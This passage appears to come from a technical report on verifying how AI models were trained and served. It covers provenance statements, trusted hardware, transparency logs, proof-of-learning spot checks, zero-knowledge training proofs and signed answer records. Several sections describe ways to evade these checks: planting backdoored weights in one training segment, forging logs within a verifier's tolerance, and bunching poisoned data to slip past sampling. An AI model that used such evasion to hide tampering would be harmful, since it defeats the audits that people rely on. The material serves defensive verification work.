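An in-toto statement lists outputs in its subject and inputs in its predicate. D1's digest, e6f0…, links the cleaning statement to the tokenising statement. The evaluation report, E1, would need a sixth statement, with M1 and the test questions as inputs.

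Linking by artefact digest can leave an artefact's origin ambiguous. The cleaning job's statement might attribute D1 to reviewed code, while a contractor states that he made an identical D1 by hand. Both are consistent with the tokenising statement. The company can resolve this by including the hash of the cleaning *statement* in the tokenising statement, next to D1's digest. If every job does this, the hash of Q1's statement fixes the whole history back to D0, and nobody can rewrite an early statement without changing all the later ones. To correct an honest mistake, such as a wrong code digest in the cleaning statement, the company then has to add a signed correction next to the statement or reissue it and every later one.

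### Searching forwards and backwards

In June, a supplier warns the company that somebody planted a conversation in its data. The company searches forwards:

1. It hashes the raw conversation and finds it in the index for D0.
2. It looks for statements with D0 as an input and finds the cleaning job, which wrote D1. The record that pairs raw and cleaned conversations shows that this one survived the cleaning.
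3. It looks for statements with D1 as an input and finds D2.
4. It does the same for D2 and finds two training runs, the one that made M1 and an April run that made a smaller model, M2.
5. It does the same for both models and finds Q1.

The company now knows it has to examine M1, M2 and Q1. The search shows which models had contact with the conversation, but not whether any of them learned something harmful from it.

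A customer with a complaint about Q1 needs the opposite search. It starts with the statement that lists Q1 as its output, then finds the statement that lists each of its inputs as an output, and repeats this until there are no more statements to find. One branch leads through M1, D2 and D1 to D0. Another ends at M0, unless M0's publisher has also released its history. A third ends at the importance file, which the company computed from sample text and could easily forget to document.

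A missing record affects the two searches differently.

| What is missing | Forward search | Backward search from Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenising statement | From D0, stops at D1 and finds no models | Stops at D2, with a visible gap |
| Quantising statement | From D0, finds M1 and M2 but not Q1 | Finds nothing |
| One dataset, D9, in the list of fine-tuning inputs | From D9, doesn't find M1 | Looks complete |

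The forward search is more dangerous because a result of "no models" can be mistaken for proof that no model is affected. The company should therefore also search backwards from every model it runs and treat any model with a gap in its history as possibly affected. If the tokenising statement is missing, M1 and M2 both trace back to a D2 of unknown origin, so both count as possibly affected. In this case the company can repair the gap by tokenising D1 again and comparing the result's digest with D2's. It can't repair the gap this way when the training job read a dataset that nobody listed.

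For queries like these, Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend GUAC, an open-source tool that gathers supply-chain records in one place. They also suggest rules that use the records to reject a bad dataset automatically, before the company pays to train on it.

### Expected steps and permitted signers

From the statements alone, a verifier can tell which steps somebody recorded, but not which steps the pipeline should have had. in-toto provides this information in a layout, a plan that the pipeline's owner signs in advance. The layout lists the steps, the keys that may sign each one, and rules for how files pass between steps. For example, the company could require that the tokenising job's input match the cleaning job's output and that two people sign the evaluation.

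Verification then fails if a step is missing, the wrong person signs or a file changes on the way. The missing tokenising statement would block M1's release in March instead of misleading the company in June. Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, presented an architecture for machine learning in which stages need valid attestations to proceed. It also detects unverified stages and stages in the wrong order.

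A layout doesn't stop a permitted signer from lying. An engineer who can use the training job's key could train on one dataset and list another. SLSA's provenance format records who ran the build, the settings they chose and the files the build used. At the third of SLSA's build levels, the engineer still decides what to run, but a hosted platform writes and signs this record and keeps the signing key where the job can't reach it.

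SLSA grew out of Google's internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, which lets a program run in production only if several people have approved its code and an approved build system has built it. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Google's build service signs provenance by default, so users don't have to do anything.

### Why training is harder to record than a software build

Training resembles a software build, with code, libraries and data as inputs and a model as the output. But a typical build runs from a script, takes minutes and costs little to repeat, whereas training, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues, is often a series of improvised steps across several systems with no central record. Restarting a run is expensive, so many training libraries let engineers add new data or code partway through.

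Isolation is difficult too. SLSA's higher levels require the program that writes the provenance to run somewhere the person who started the job doesn't control. For models, this requires a reusable training service that supports graphics processors or similar chips, which ordinary build services rarely need. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues thought fully isolating training would be difficult and costly.

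A statement written in good faith from the starting configuration can be false by the end of a long run, for example if an engineer halves the learning rate on the second day. To avoid this, the company can split the run at a checkpoint. One statement then covers the step from M0 to C5 with the old configuration, and the next covers the step from C5 to M1 with the new one. Both searches still work, and the change is visible in the history.

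In 2024, Google was adopting SLSA's format to link each model to the service account that trained it. A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person. An insider who overwrites the weights can't produce that account's signature, so Google notices the change. The link doesn't cover the training data, which Google planned to add later.

### Bills of materials

Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that an AI bill of materials covers what is in an artefact, while signed provenance also covers how it was made. If the company fine-tunes one model on support conversations and then on examples of refusals, and another on the same data in reverse order, the two models have identical ingredients but may behave quite differently.

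The two kinds of record are also made at different times. Anyone can compile a bill of materials months after training, from memory if necessary, whereas Chaudhuri and colleagues consider provenance useful for security only if a trusted system generates it during the job. Google Cloud's k8s-aibom tool compiles bills of materials by observing a running Kubernetes cluster. This could reveal that a team is using an unapproved model, but not that the model was trained on D1, because the training is over by then.

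A bill of materials can include stronger evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes a small demonstration in which a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers, ties the inputs of a fine-tuning run to its output. The demonstration's sponsors present it as a step towards a "Secure AI BOM" that would cover all the software used in training. Galanou (2025) also links bills of materials to the artefacts of an attested build.

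In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues doubted that the industry needed a separate AI bill of materials, because provenance and a model's published description could together contain the same information, though they said their view might change. Governments have since favoured bills of materials, as the G7's minimum contents show, so a supplier may well need both. It makes sense to generate the bill from the signed statements so that the two are consistent.

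### Three ways to capture the links

The tokenising and fine-tuning statements are useful only if they list every input. The three automatic methods mentioned earlier (logging in data libraries, mining storage logs and running jobs in a sandbox) would each establish in a different way that the training job read D2.

| Method | How it finds D2 | What it can miss | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
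| Logging in data libraries | The loading library records D2's identifier | Files that the program opens without the library | Changes to every library in use |
| Mining infrastructure logs | The storage log lists the files that the job opened, and a later program matches them to D2 | Which dataset a file belongs to, and data that never touched the storage system | Careful matching, but no change to training code |
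| Sandbox | The job declares D2, and the sandbox blocks and records everything else | Data that enters through a hole in the sandbox | Every team has to use it |

An engineer might add 5,000 conversations to a run already under way. If his script opens the file directly, the library's log won't record it. The storage log will show the file if it was on the company's shared storage, but not if he sent it straight from his laptop. A sandbox would have blocked the file in both cases.

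A full sandbox is hard to build for training, so the best compromise is probably to combine the other two methods. The library gives the inputs clear names, and the company then searches the storage log for any file that no statement lists. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Google was exploring using its storage logs this way because it already recorded data access comprehensively.

They also warn that provenance is difficult to add to an existing workflow, and advise starting by giving each dataset and model a unique identifier and versions that nobody can change. Some tools reduce the work. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* mentions MLflow2PROV, which extracts lineage from software that many engineers already use to track experiments. The paper also cautions against asking a language model to fill gaps in old records, because the model may invent a plausible link.

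Someone can also edit or delete an ordinary log after training. FG-Trac, the system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), gathers log entries into a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a blockchain, so any later edit gives a different root. FG-Trac can't correct an entry that was false when the program wrote it.

### How Atlas works

Atlas, the Intel system that hashes every artefact entering or leaving a pipeline, combines most of these parts. Intel presents it as help for organisations that pay others to train models or start from somebody else's. If the company sends M0 and D2 to an outside training provider, the process runs as follows:

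1. Atlas's client program hashes M0, D2 and the other inputs. A verification service compares these digests with known good values and checks where the inputs came from.
2. The provider runs the job inside a trusted execution environment, while the client records changes to the weights, settings and software.
3. When the job ends, the client hashes M1 and writes a statement about the run. It signs the statement with a key generated inside the trusted execution environment.
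4. The statement includes the hash of the earlier statement behind each input that passed the checks, which creates the chain.
5. The client sends the statement to a transparency log.

A verifier first checks the signatures and digests, then whether the job ran as expected, and finally the history of the inputs. The verifier's policy determines how far back to go. A bank might stop at M0, while the company would want to reach D0. Each pipeline can have its own Merkle tree in the log, and each tree can include the root of the previous pipeline's tree, so a verifier doesn't have to search one enormous tree.

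Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype on Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines on Kubernetes. A helper program runs next to each job and writes the records in C2PA's format. An extended version of Sigstore's Rekor stores them.

Atlas was tested on two pipelines. One took BERT, an early language model whose standard versions have 110 and 340 million parameters, from fine-tuning to deployment. The other used the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, in versions based on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time in every test, mainly because it had to create records. Verification time grew in proportion to the model's size. Running checks in parallel and reusing earlier results cut verification time by up to 50 per cent compared with an unoptimised version of Atlas.

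These figures are encouraging but preliminary, as Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge. M1 has about four times as many parameters as the largest models in the tests. Large models also need runs across several machines, but the team left these for future work because the trusted environments on all the machines would have to coordinate their statements.

The incomplete coverage of graphics processors is a bigger gap. The prototype relies on Intel TDX, which protects a virtual machine on the main processor. Atlas secures the transfer of data to the graphics processor, but full coverage depends on newer hardware. A model like M1 does most of its arithmetic on the graphics processor, so a statement about the main processor alone leaves out the most important part of training.

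The prototype puts the verification code in the same helper program that writes the records. This was easier to build, but a customer who distrusts the training provider should run the verifier on a separate machine.

Intel Labs warns that the public version of the tool, *Atlas CLI* 0.3.0, is unstable and not intended for production. It can store records in Rekor, in Atlas's own log or in ordinary files, and support for TDX is optional. Someone who receives an Atlas record should therefore check how the sender made it. Without TDX, the record is an ordinary signed statement, and its accuracy depends on the signer's honesty.

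### What trusted hardware vouches for

With TDX, the processor hashes a virtual machine's software as the machine starts. The training program can later request a report that contains those hashes and 64 bytes in which the program puts the hash of its statement. A key rooted in the hardware signs the report. The verifier checks this signature, compares the software hashes with those of the expected training software, and checks that the statement's hash matches the one in the report. If the hardware is sound, the provider can't forge the report even though it owns the computer.

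The measurements describe the software when it starts, so they don't show changes an attacker may make later. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, point out that an attacker could exploit a flaw in a library such as PyTorch to replace the weights after the program has hashed them, and the signed report would still look correct.

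The EVOLVE system has a monitor that checks where the program writes in memory and which functions it calls indirectly. If code from outside the requested operation writes to the output, the monitor changes a value in the signed report from 1 to 0. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. The tests covered simple models answering requests, so they give little idea of how much monitoring would slow the training of a language model.

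MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) distinguishes between evidence about the platform, the software image and the program's behaviour while it runs. A provider that attests only the first two can truthfully say that it trained M1 in a trusted execution environment, but a customer could easily assume that this also covers the program's behaviour.

Support for graphics processors has improved since the Atlas prototype. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* tested attestation across the main processor and NVIDIA's H100 graphics processors on rented cloud machines. The basic protections worked as intended. However, the machines measured firmware whose source code was not available, so a verifier could confirm that it was the expected version but could not inspect what it did. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a single check at start-up,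 so later changes need separate evidence on graphics processors too.

### What a public log can reveal

A public history reveals more than a single signature. M0 is a public model, so a competitor can hash it and search the log for the digest, 3f18…. If that digest appears in the statement for an unreleased model, the competitor knows which base the company chose. The same search works for public datasets. The number of fine-tuning statements shows how many attempts the company made, and their dates show how long each took. If two customers' models list the same private dataset, each customer can see that the company also used it for the other's model.

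A company can keep its statements private by logging a salted hash of each one and showing the statements only to auditors. FG-Trac publishes a single root for a whole batch, so the public record stays the same size while the private ledger grows with every event. An auditor who receives a statement and its inclusion proof can confirm that the company committed to that statement earlier.

Hiding the contents weakens the log in two ways. The owner of a stolen key can no longer spot the thief's signature, because a salted hash hides the signer's identity. A dishonest company could also log two contradictory statements about M1 and later show auditors the more flattering one. Auditors can make this harder by requiring a numbered statement for every run and asking to see a complete batch.

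Using both a public and a private log suits most companies. The signature on a released model such as Q1 can go in the public log, since the model is public anyway and outsiders have most reason to watch for forgeries of it. The statements about D0, D1 and the checkpoints can go in the private log, and the company publishes only that log's roots.

### When a signature algorithm weakens

Someone may need M1's history in ten years, when the algorithm used for its signatures may no longer be secure. A forger could then write a false cleaning statement, date it 2026 and give it a valid signature. A verifier would have two contradictory statements and no way to tell which is true. The company therefore needs evidence that the true statement existed before anyone could forge a signature.

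A timestamping service can provide it by signing the statement's digest together with the current time, and an entry in a transparency log does much the same. But the service and the log use signature algorithms that can weaken too, so the company has to renew the evidence in time:

1. While the old algorithm is still safe, the company gathers all its statements with their signatures, certificates and log proofs.
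2. It hashes them into a Merkle tree.
3. It signs the root with a post-quantum algorithm and has a timestamping service do the same.
4. In 2036, a verifier checks the new signature and timestamp, uses an inclusion proof to find the cleaning statement, and accepts its old signature because it existed before the algorithm failed.

One new signature can cover thousands of old statements, which saves space because post-quantum signatures are large (4,627 bytes for ML-DSA-87). If each statement includes the hash of the one before it, re-signing only Q1's statement protects the chain back to D0, but not statements on other branches, such as those for M2 and E1.

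Renewing a signature after the old one could be forged shows only that the company vouches for the record today. Old copies of a log's root can still help if independent monitors saved them. If the cleaning statement has a valid inclusion proof under a root that several monitors saved in 2026, the verifier can confirm that the statement existed by then without relying on the old signature. For a record from a trusted execution environment, the company can't have the processor attest to a finished run again, so it has to preserve the original report and cover it with a new signature and timestamp.

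It is hard to know how much time is left. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 names no algorithms, so a company can't tell from it whether its own signatures are affected.

The sensible response is to extend the NSA's 2025 advice on quantum-resistant signatures from datasets to the whole history. Renewal should start now, with records that must last a long time and that nobody can recreate. M1's fine-tuning statement should come before D2's tokenising statement, because the company can tokenise D1 again. During the changeover, the company can sign new statements with both an old and a post-quantum algorithm and tell verifiers to require both signatures, so that a forger would have to break both algorithms.

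A weakened hash algorithm would do more damage, because the links are digests. The company could rehash any file it still has, but not the checkpoints it deleted. For those, it could only give the old digests new timestamps before the algorithm failed. SHA-256 shows no sign of failing, but the NSA's list for national security systems specifies the longer SHA-384 and SHA-512, so a supplier to those systems may have to rehash its files anyway. If the company computes both a SHA-256 and a SHA-512 digest when it first writes each file, it adds only 64 bytes to each record and won't need the file later for rehashing.

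## Can the records show that the stated training produced the model?

Without trusted hardware, the company's statement that it made M1 by training M0 on D2 is only as reliable as its signer. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original and would probably produce slightly different weights, even if the company's statement were true.

Checkpoints allow a test that takes less computation. An auditor can load one saved state, repeat a short stretch of training and see whether it leads to the next saved state.

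### Rerunning segments chosen at random

Suppose the company saves the full training state after every 10 of its 10,000 updates, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. The test then has five steps:

1. Before training, the company publishes the digests of M0, D2, the training code, the configuration and the order of the data.
2. During the run, it hashes every saved state. At the end, it builds a Merkle tree over these hashes and publishes the root.
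3. Only then does the auditor choose segments, using a random value that nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of a later block on a public blockchain.
4. For each chosen segment, the company hands over the states at its start and end, with their inclusion proofs, and the conversations it used in between.
5. The auditor loads the first state, runs the ten updates and compares the result with the second state.

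If the company knew in advance which segments the auditor would check, it could compute those honestly and invent the rest.

The segments must also form a chain from M0 to M1, with each later segment starting from the state in which the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, SciCheck, does not yet require this, so a dishonest scientist could commit to the segments of one run and hand over the model from another. Comparing the hashes where segments meet would prevent this with almost no extra computation.

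### What 60 checks can catch

Call a segment forged if honest training from its first state would not lead to its last. If a share f of the segments is forged, one random check misses the forgery with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one forged segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the company skipped 5 per cent of the training to save money, and the auditor checks 60 segments. The chance of detecting the omission is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent, and the auditor has to repeat only 600 updates, 6 per cent of the run. This chance does not depend on the length of the run, so 60 checks would work just as well for a million segments.

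If only one segment in 1,000 is forged, the same 60 checks have a probability of 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6 per cent, of finding it. To reach 95 per cent, the auditor would have to check 950 different segments, because the chance of finding a single forged segment equals the share of the run that the auditor repeats.

An insider can do serious damage by tampering with a single segment. If they swap in backdoored weights just after update 5,000 and the rest of the training is honest, the other 999 segments will still pass a check. Random checks are therefore a good defence against a contractor who skips work, but not against a saboteur who needs to make only one change.

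Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of small neural network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They forged runs by stopping the training early and filling in the rest of the record, then checked ten segments of 50 updates in each run.

| Share of the run forged | Share that should pass, at most | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 35 per cent | 31 to 49 per cent |
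| 30 per cent | 3 per cent | 2 to 4 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent | None |

The 49 per cent came from the image classifier, where 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of those, none of the ten checks landed on a forged segment. The checks caught every run in which the researchers poisoned the labels or altered the gradients throughout, because every segment was wrong. For tampering in a single segment, the researchers put the chance of detection at only 1.5 to 12 per cent.

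They also tried to detect forged runs without repeating any training, by looking for unusual gradient statistics. This failed when the forger copied statistics from an honest stretch of training and added a little noise. The detectors rated a forged run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Why honest reruns differ

The simplest comparison would be to hash the auditor's result and check it against the committed digest. This often fails even when everyone is honest, because computers store numbers with limited precision, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example:

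- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

A graphics processor splits each large sum into many parts and works on them at the same time. The order in which it combines the parts depends on the processor type and software, and some operations can give different results even between two runs on the same machine. Each small difference then feeds into the next update.

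A trainer can avoid the problem by recording how the processor rounded its results, so that the auditor can reproduce them exactly. *OVIG* estimates that one such method needs almost 1,150 times the storage of its own approach and has 4.75 times the overhead. Most systems instead accept a result that is close enough. The auditor then needs the saved states themselves, because comparing digests doesn't reveal how close two sets of weights are.

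Nguyen and colleagues measure the distance between the auditor's result and the committed one, and divide it by the distance that the weights moved during the segment. An exact match scores 0, and a segment that nobody computed scores 1. They set the limit at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest run, or at a small fixed minimum if that is higher. For the image classifier, the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across runs, which is very loose at the upper end. In the remaining one of the 22 forged runs that passed, a check did land on a segment in which the forger had computed only 35 of the 50 updates, but the error was 0.58, below the limit of 0.65.

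### How attackers exploit the tolerance

Ordinary rounding errors point in different directions and partly cancel out, but an attacker can push the weights in the same direction every time. Suppose the limit allows an error of size t in each of the 1,000 segments. Random errors of that size would typically add up to about 32t, which is t times the square root of 1,000. Deliberate errors could add up to 1,000t, and an auditor who checked every segment would find none over the limit. Later training may undo some of the attacker's changes, but the auditor can't rely on that.

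This weakness has been known almost as long as the method. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that trainers log their checkpoints and data so that a verifier could rerun parts of the training. They wanted faking a log for a stolen model to take as much computation as training the model honestly.

Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed how to fake a proof-of-learning with less computation. The thief trains for a few steps, then makes small changes to the training data so that a further step appears to lead to the stolen weights. The thief can also choose intermediate weights that stay just within the verifier's tolerance. Zhang and colleagues noted that reruns usually differ more early in training than later, so a fixed tolerance is too loose by the end, and suggested tightening it as training proceeds.

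*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reviews these attacks and describes a useful defence, which is to check the largest updates first. A forger who joins two unrelated runs leaves a big jump in the weights at the join. The same defence would help against the insider who swaps in new weights halfway through the run. To avoid a visible jump, the insider would have to spread the change over many segments, which random checks would be more likely to find. A backdoor that needs only a small change to the weights could still escape detection.

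In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different test, proof-of-training-data. A model fits examples unusually well for a short time after training on them, so a verifier can look for signs of the declared data in each checkpoint. But Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show all those signs and still have learned from extra, undeclared data.

*OVIG*, from June 2026, keeps the rerun but changes what the auditor compares. The auditor repeats a segment of training, then computes gradients on the same batch for both its own final weights and those the trainer committed to. It examines the full range of differences between the two sets of gradients, from smallest to largest. This is meant to expose large changes to a few weights, which a single overall distance can hide. The allowed differences are three times those measured in honest reruns on ten types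 of graphics processor, to leave a safety margin.

To test the limits, the researchers simulated an attacker who knew them and deviated as far as the limits allowed. They used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and trained about 25 million of them. The attacker tried to change 100 chosen predictions in which the model had only narrowly favored its answer.

| Check the attacker had to pass | Predictions changed |
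|---|---|
| None | 86 per cent |
| Proof-of-training-data, in a ten-step version | 86 per cent |
| Distance between weights, after every update | None |
| Distance between weights, after every 2,000 updates | 100 per cent |
| *OVIG*'s gradient comparison, after every 2,000 updates | None |

The comparison also caught every instance of four simpler kinds of cheating, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or secretly using lower precision. These strong results apply only to the segments that the auditor opens. *OVIG* also doesn't cover attacks aimed directly at the optimiser state, where an attacker can hide a change to the model.

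### Checking without keeping every checkpoint

A thousand full checkpoints of M1's training would take about 112 terabytes. SciCheck reduces storage by drawing segments during the run, each time the scientist publishes the root for a pass through the data. The scientist keeps the drawn segments and deletes the rest. In the tests, this reduced storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what keeping everything would need.

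It also creates a new weakness. If the auditor will check ten segments and all ten have come up by the halfway point, the scientist can safely forge the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately whether to check each segment, with the same probability every time, so that there is never a safe period. In their experiments they drew the segments at the start and did not build the public ledger, so nobody has tested this part against a scientist who watches the draws.

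With its single pass through D2, the company could instead publish a root after every 100 segments. It would then have to store about 11 terabytes of recent checkpoints, plus the ones chosen for checking. But if someone later becomes suspicious of segment 612 and the draw didn't select it, nobody can rerun it, because the checkpoint it started from has been deleted.

*OVIG* reduces storage by using longer segments between checkpoints. Keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 updates instead of after every update cut the estimated storage for a run of a million updates from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. When each of five committee members repeated 5 per cent of the segments, the total computation was 14.3 per cent higher than for training without checks. These figures are for 25 million trainable parameters and an optimiser that stores no running averages. Fine-tuning all 8 billion of M1's parameters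 with Adam would need far more storage.

Liu and Sharma avoid stored checkpoints almost entirely by repeating updates straight away, on the trainer's own machine. For each update, a program running beside the training job does the following:

1. It records a hash of the batch, a hash of the optimiser state and a short fingerprint of the weights.
2. After the update, it records the new state in the same way.
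3. It uses the record so far to make a random choice, with a 1 per cent chance that it will check this update.
4. If the update is chosen, the program restores the earlier state, repeats the update and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one.

The fingerprint is a much smaller set of numbers, produced by multiplying each block of weights by a fixed matrix. An attacker who wants to change the weights without changing the fingerprint has to alter many weights at once, so a spot check of individual weights is more likely to find the change.

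Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. The checks almost always detected additions, removals and substitutions of training data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

In those tests, however, the changes were spread evenly over the run. If an attacker slips 250 undeclared conversations into M1's training, one per update, checking 1 per cent of updates catches the attack with probability 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92 per cent. If the attacker packs them into three updates of up to 100 conversations each, the chance falls to 3 per cent. The poison may work less well when concentrated, but the attacker can test that beforehand.

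The trainer must also not be able to keep retrying until its cheating goes undetected. Liu and Sharma therefore have the verifier register each attempt, and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

### Proving every update

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer turns each update into a long list of equations, commits to all the values in them and proves that the equations hold. The proof covers every update, so a single forged update makes it fail. It also keeps the data and weights private.

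Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose the trainer claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The verifier picks a random vector, say (1, 3). Multiplying it by B gives (23, 31), and multiplying that by A gives (85, 193). Multiplying (1, 3) by C also gives (85, 193), so the claim passes. If the trainer had changed the 22 to 23, the last result would have been (88, 193). For large matrices, this takes far less work than multiplying A by B again. Proof systems for neural networks use a related technique called sumcheck, which works on committed values that the verifier never sees.

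The trainer has to do much more work because the proof must account for every intermediate value. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training and showed how to combine proofs for different layers and steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image model.

Newer systems can handle language models by proving only the training of an adapter, which leaves the base model unchanged. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proof for one update takes 122 to 249 seconds on a single data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the update itself, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). At that rate, proving 10,000 updates would take about two to four weeks. The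 company could split the work across several machines, but it would still pay for all of it, and the proof would cover an adapter instead of a fully fine-tuned M1.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, from October 2025, reports a faster time of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update, using two to four processors. It combines the proofs for a whole run into one of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in under 200 milliseconds. Xia and colleagues list the paper's model size as not reported, so it is hard to say how much of the speedup comes from a better method.

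These proofs avoid random sampling, but they still involve approximation. The equations work with whole numbers, so *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* rounds the model's values and replaces some functions with simpler ones. Its proof accepts errors up to a declared limit. The resulting model was slightly worse at predicting text, with perplexity 2 to 3 per cent higher. Many large-model proofs also rely on elliptic curves, so their guarantees could weaken over time, as those of signatures can.

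Liang and colleagues think proving every step of a large language model's training would take too much computation, so they prove the model's test score instead. The company would first commit to M1, the auditor would then choose test questions, and the company would prove M1's score on them without revealing the weights. The computation needed for this proof doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, the parts of the calculation they measured took 131 seconds to prove. Such a proof could replace trust in whoever ran the evaluation behind E1, but it provides no evidence about D2 or how the company trained M1.

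### What each method assumes

| Method | Largest model tested | What the verifier needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 parameters | The dataset and the chosen checkpoints | The verifier is honest, and the trainer can't predict the draws |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | The starting state, the final model and the signed record | The trainer can't forge or alter the checking program |
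| *OVIG* | 4 billion, with about 25 million trained in the attack tests | The data, the settings and the chosen checkpoints | Most of the committee is honest, and cheats respond to financial penalties |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Not reported | The proof and the published digests | The cryptography is sound |

SciCheck and *OVIG* are awkward for the company because D2 contains its customers' conversations. *OVIG* does not keep data private during an audit. The company could let an auditor work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement, but an outside customer would then have to trust the auditor.

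SciCheck's verifier must also train a complete reference model to set the tolerance. Verification therefore takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training once, although checking each additional submission's segments takes less than 1.5 seconds.

Training Witnesses keeps the data private, but its checking program runs on a computer that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer can't extract its secrets or imitate the program. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer has a copy of the program and months to study it. Running the program in a trusted execution environment would replace this assumption with trust in the hardware.

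*OVIG* requires the trainer to pay a deposit, which the trainer loses if a check fails. In one example, with 5 per cent of the segments checked, a deposit of about $493 was enough to make cheating unprofitable. A deposit of that size may deter a contractor who wants to save on computing, but it would not deter a saboteur who expects to gain millions from a backdoor.

### What a correct training record leaves open

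All these methods test whether the computation followed the record, so a model trained as recorded on poisoned data passes. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the data, so the verifier cannot notice the poisoning.

Undeclared data can also come from outside the dataset. For instance, a training program's code could contain thousands of extra conversations. Liu and Sharma therefore save the exact program that performs each update and measure its size. They don't check the starting weights this way, though these could already contain the effects of secret training. For M1, the auditor can compare M0's digest with the one M0's publisher signed. If the company trains a model from scratch, the auditor should ask it to generate the random starting weights from a published seed.

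A correct record of M1's training also cannot show that no other run took place. The company may have trained 20 models on D2 and released the one with the best test score. It may also have trained a separate model on conversations it had promised not to use. SciCheck's ledger is designed to keep every run a scientist submits, including rejected ones, but it deliberately leaves out earlier experiments. To find unrecorded runs, an auditor would need other evidence, such as a complete account of how the company used its processors.

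## What can be signed about a model's outputs?

Even a perfect record of M1's training doesn't show what the company's models tell its customers. Suppose a customer asks in May whether she can return a kettle after 40 days, and Q1 answers, "Yes, you have 60 days." The real limit is 30 days. When the company refuses the refund in June, her only evidence is a screenshot, which she could have faked.

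A signed output record would be much better evidence. The company's serving program would write one for every answer:

```
Record:      number 84,729
Model:       Q1, root digest 2c7e…
Settings:    system prompt, sampling, seed, digest 44c1…
Question:    the customer's messages, digest 9ab3…
Added text:  order details and returns policy, digest 1d70…
Answer:      the full text, digest e27d…
Time:        14 May, 10:32:07 UTC
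Signed by:   the company's serving job
```

The record has to cover everything the model read, including any text the serving program added. The customer never saw that text, so the company hashes it separately from her messages. The digests need salts, because otherwise anyone could guess a short answer such as "Yes", hash it and compare the result with the digest.

### Which disputes the record settles

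If the customer keeps the texts, their salts and the record, a mediator can recompute the digests and check the signature. The company then can't deny that it gave this answer to this question. It could still lie about the date, because its own server supplied the time. An independent timestamp or log entry helps guard against this.

The record also protects the company, because a customer could type "Repeat after me: you have won a free kettle" and publish only the signed reply. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, warns that anyone with access to a model can obtain signatures this way, and recommends tying each output to its input. The mediator should therefore ask for the customer's message as well as the reply.

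A faked answer has no valid signature, but a missing signature proves little if the provider signs only some of its answers. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, borrows a solution from email. The provider publishes a notice under its own domain name to state whether it signs every answer. If it signs them all, a missing signature is a reason for suspicion.

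None of this shows that Q1 produced the answer. When demand is high, the company could send questions to a smaller model and still put Q1's digest in the record. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save money, such as skipping layers, shortening the context or reusing an old answer to a similar question. The signature can't rule these out, because the company that could be doing them is also the signer.

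Which model produced an output matters to a hospital that approved one particular model, or to a company that pays a hosting firm to run its model, though the kettle customer may not care which model misinformed her.

### Answers from trusted hardware

The company can run the serving program in a trusted execution environment. The program checks Q1's digest as it loads the weights, and the hardware's signed report covers the key that signs the answers. Another draft at the IETF defines a receipt for a single answer. The receipt refers to such a report, but the draft covers only Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX.

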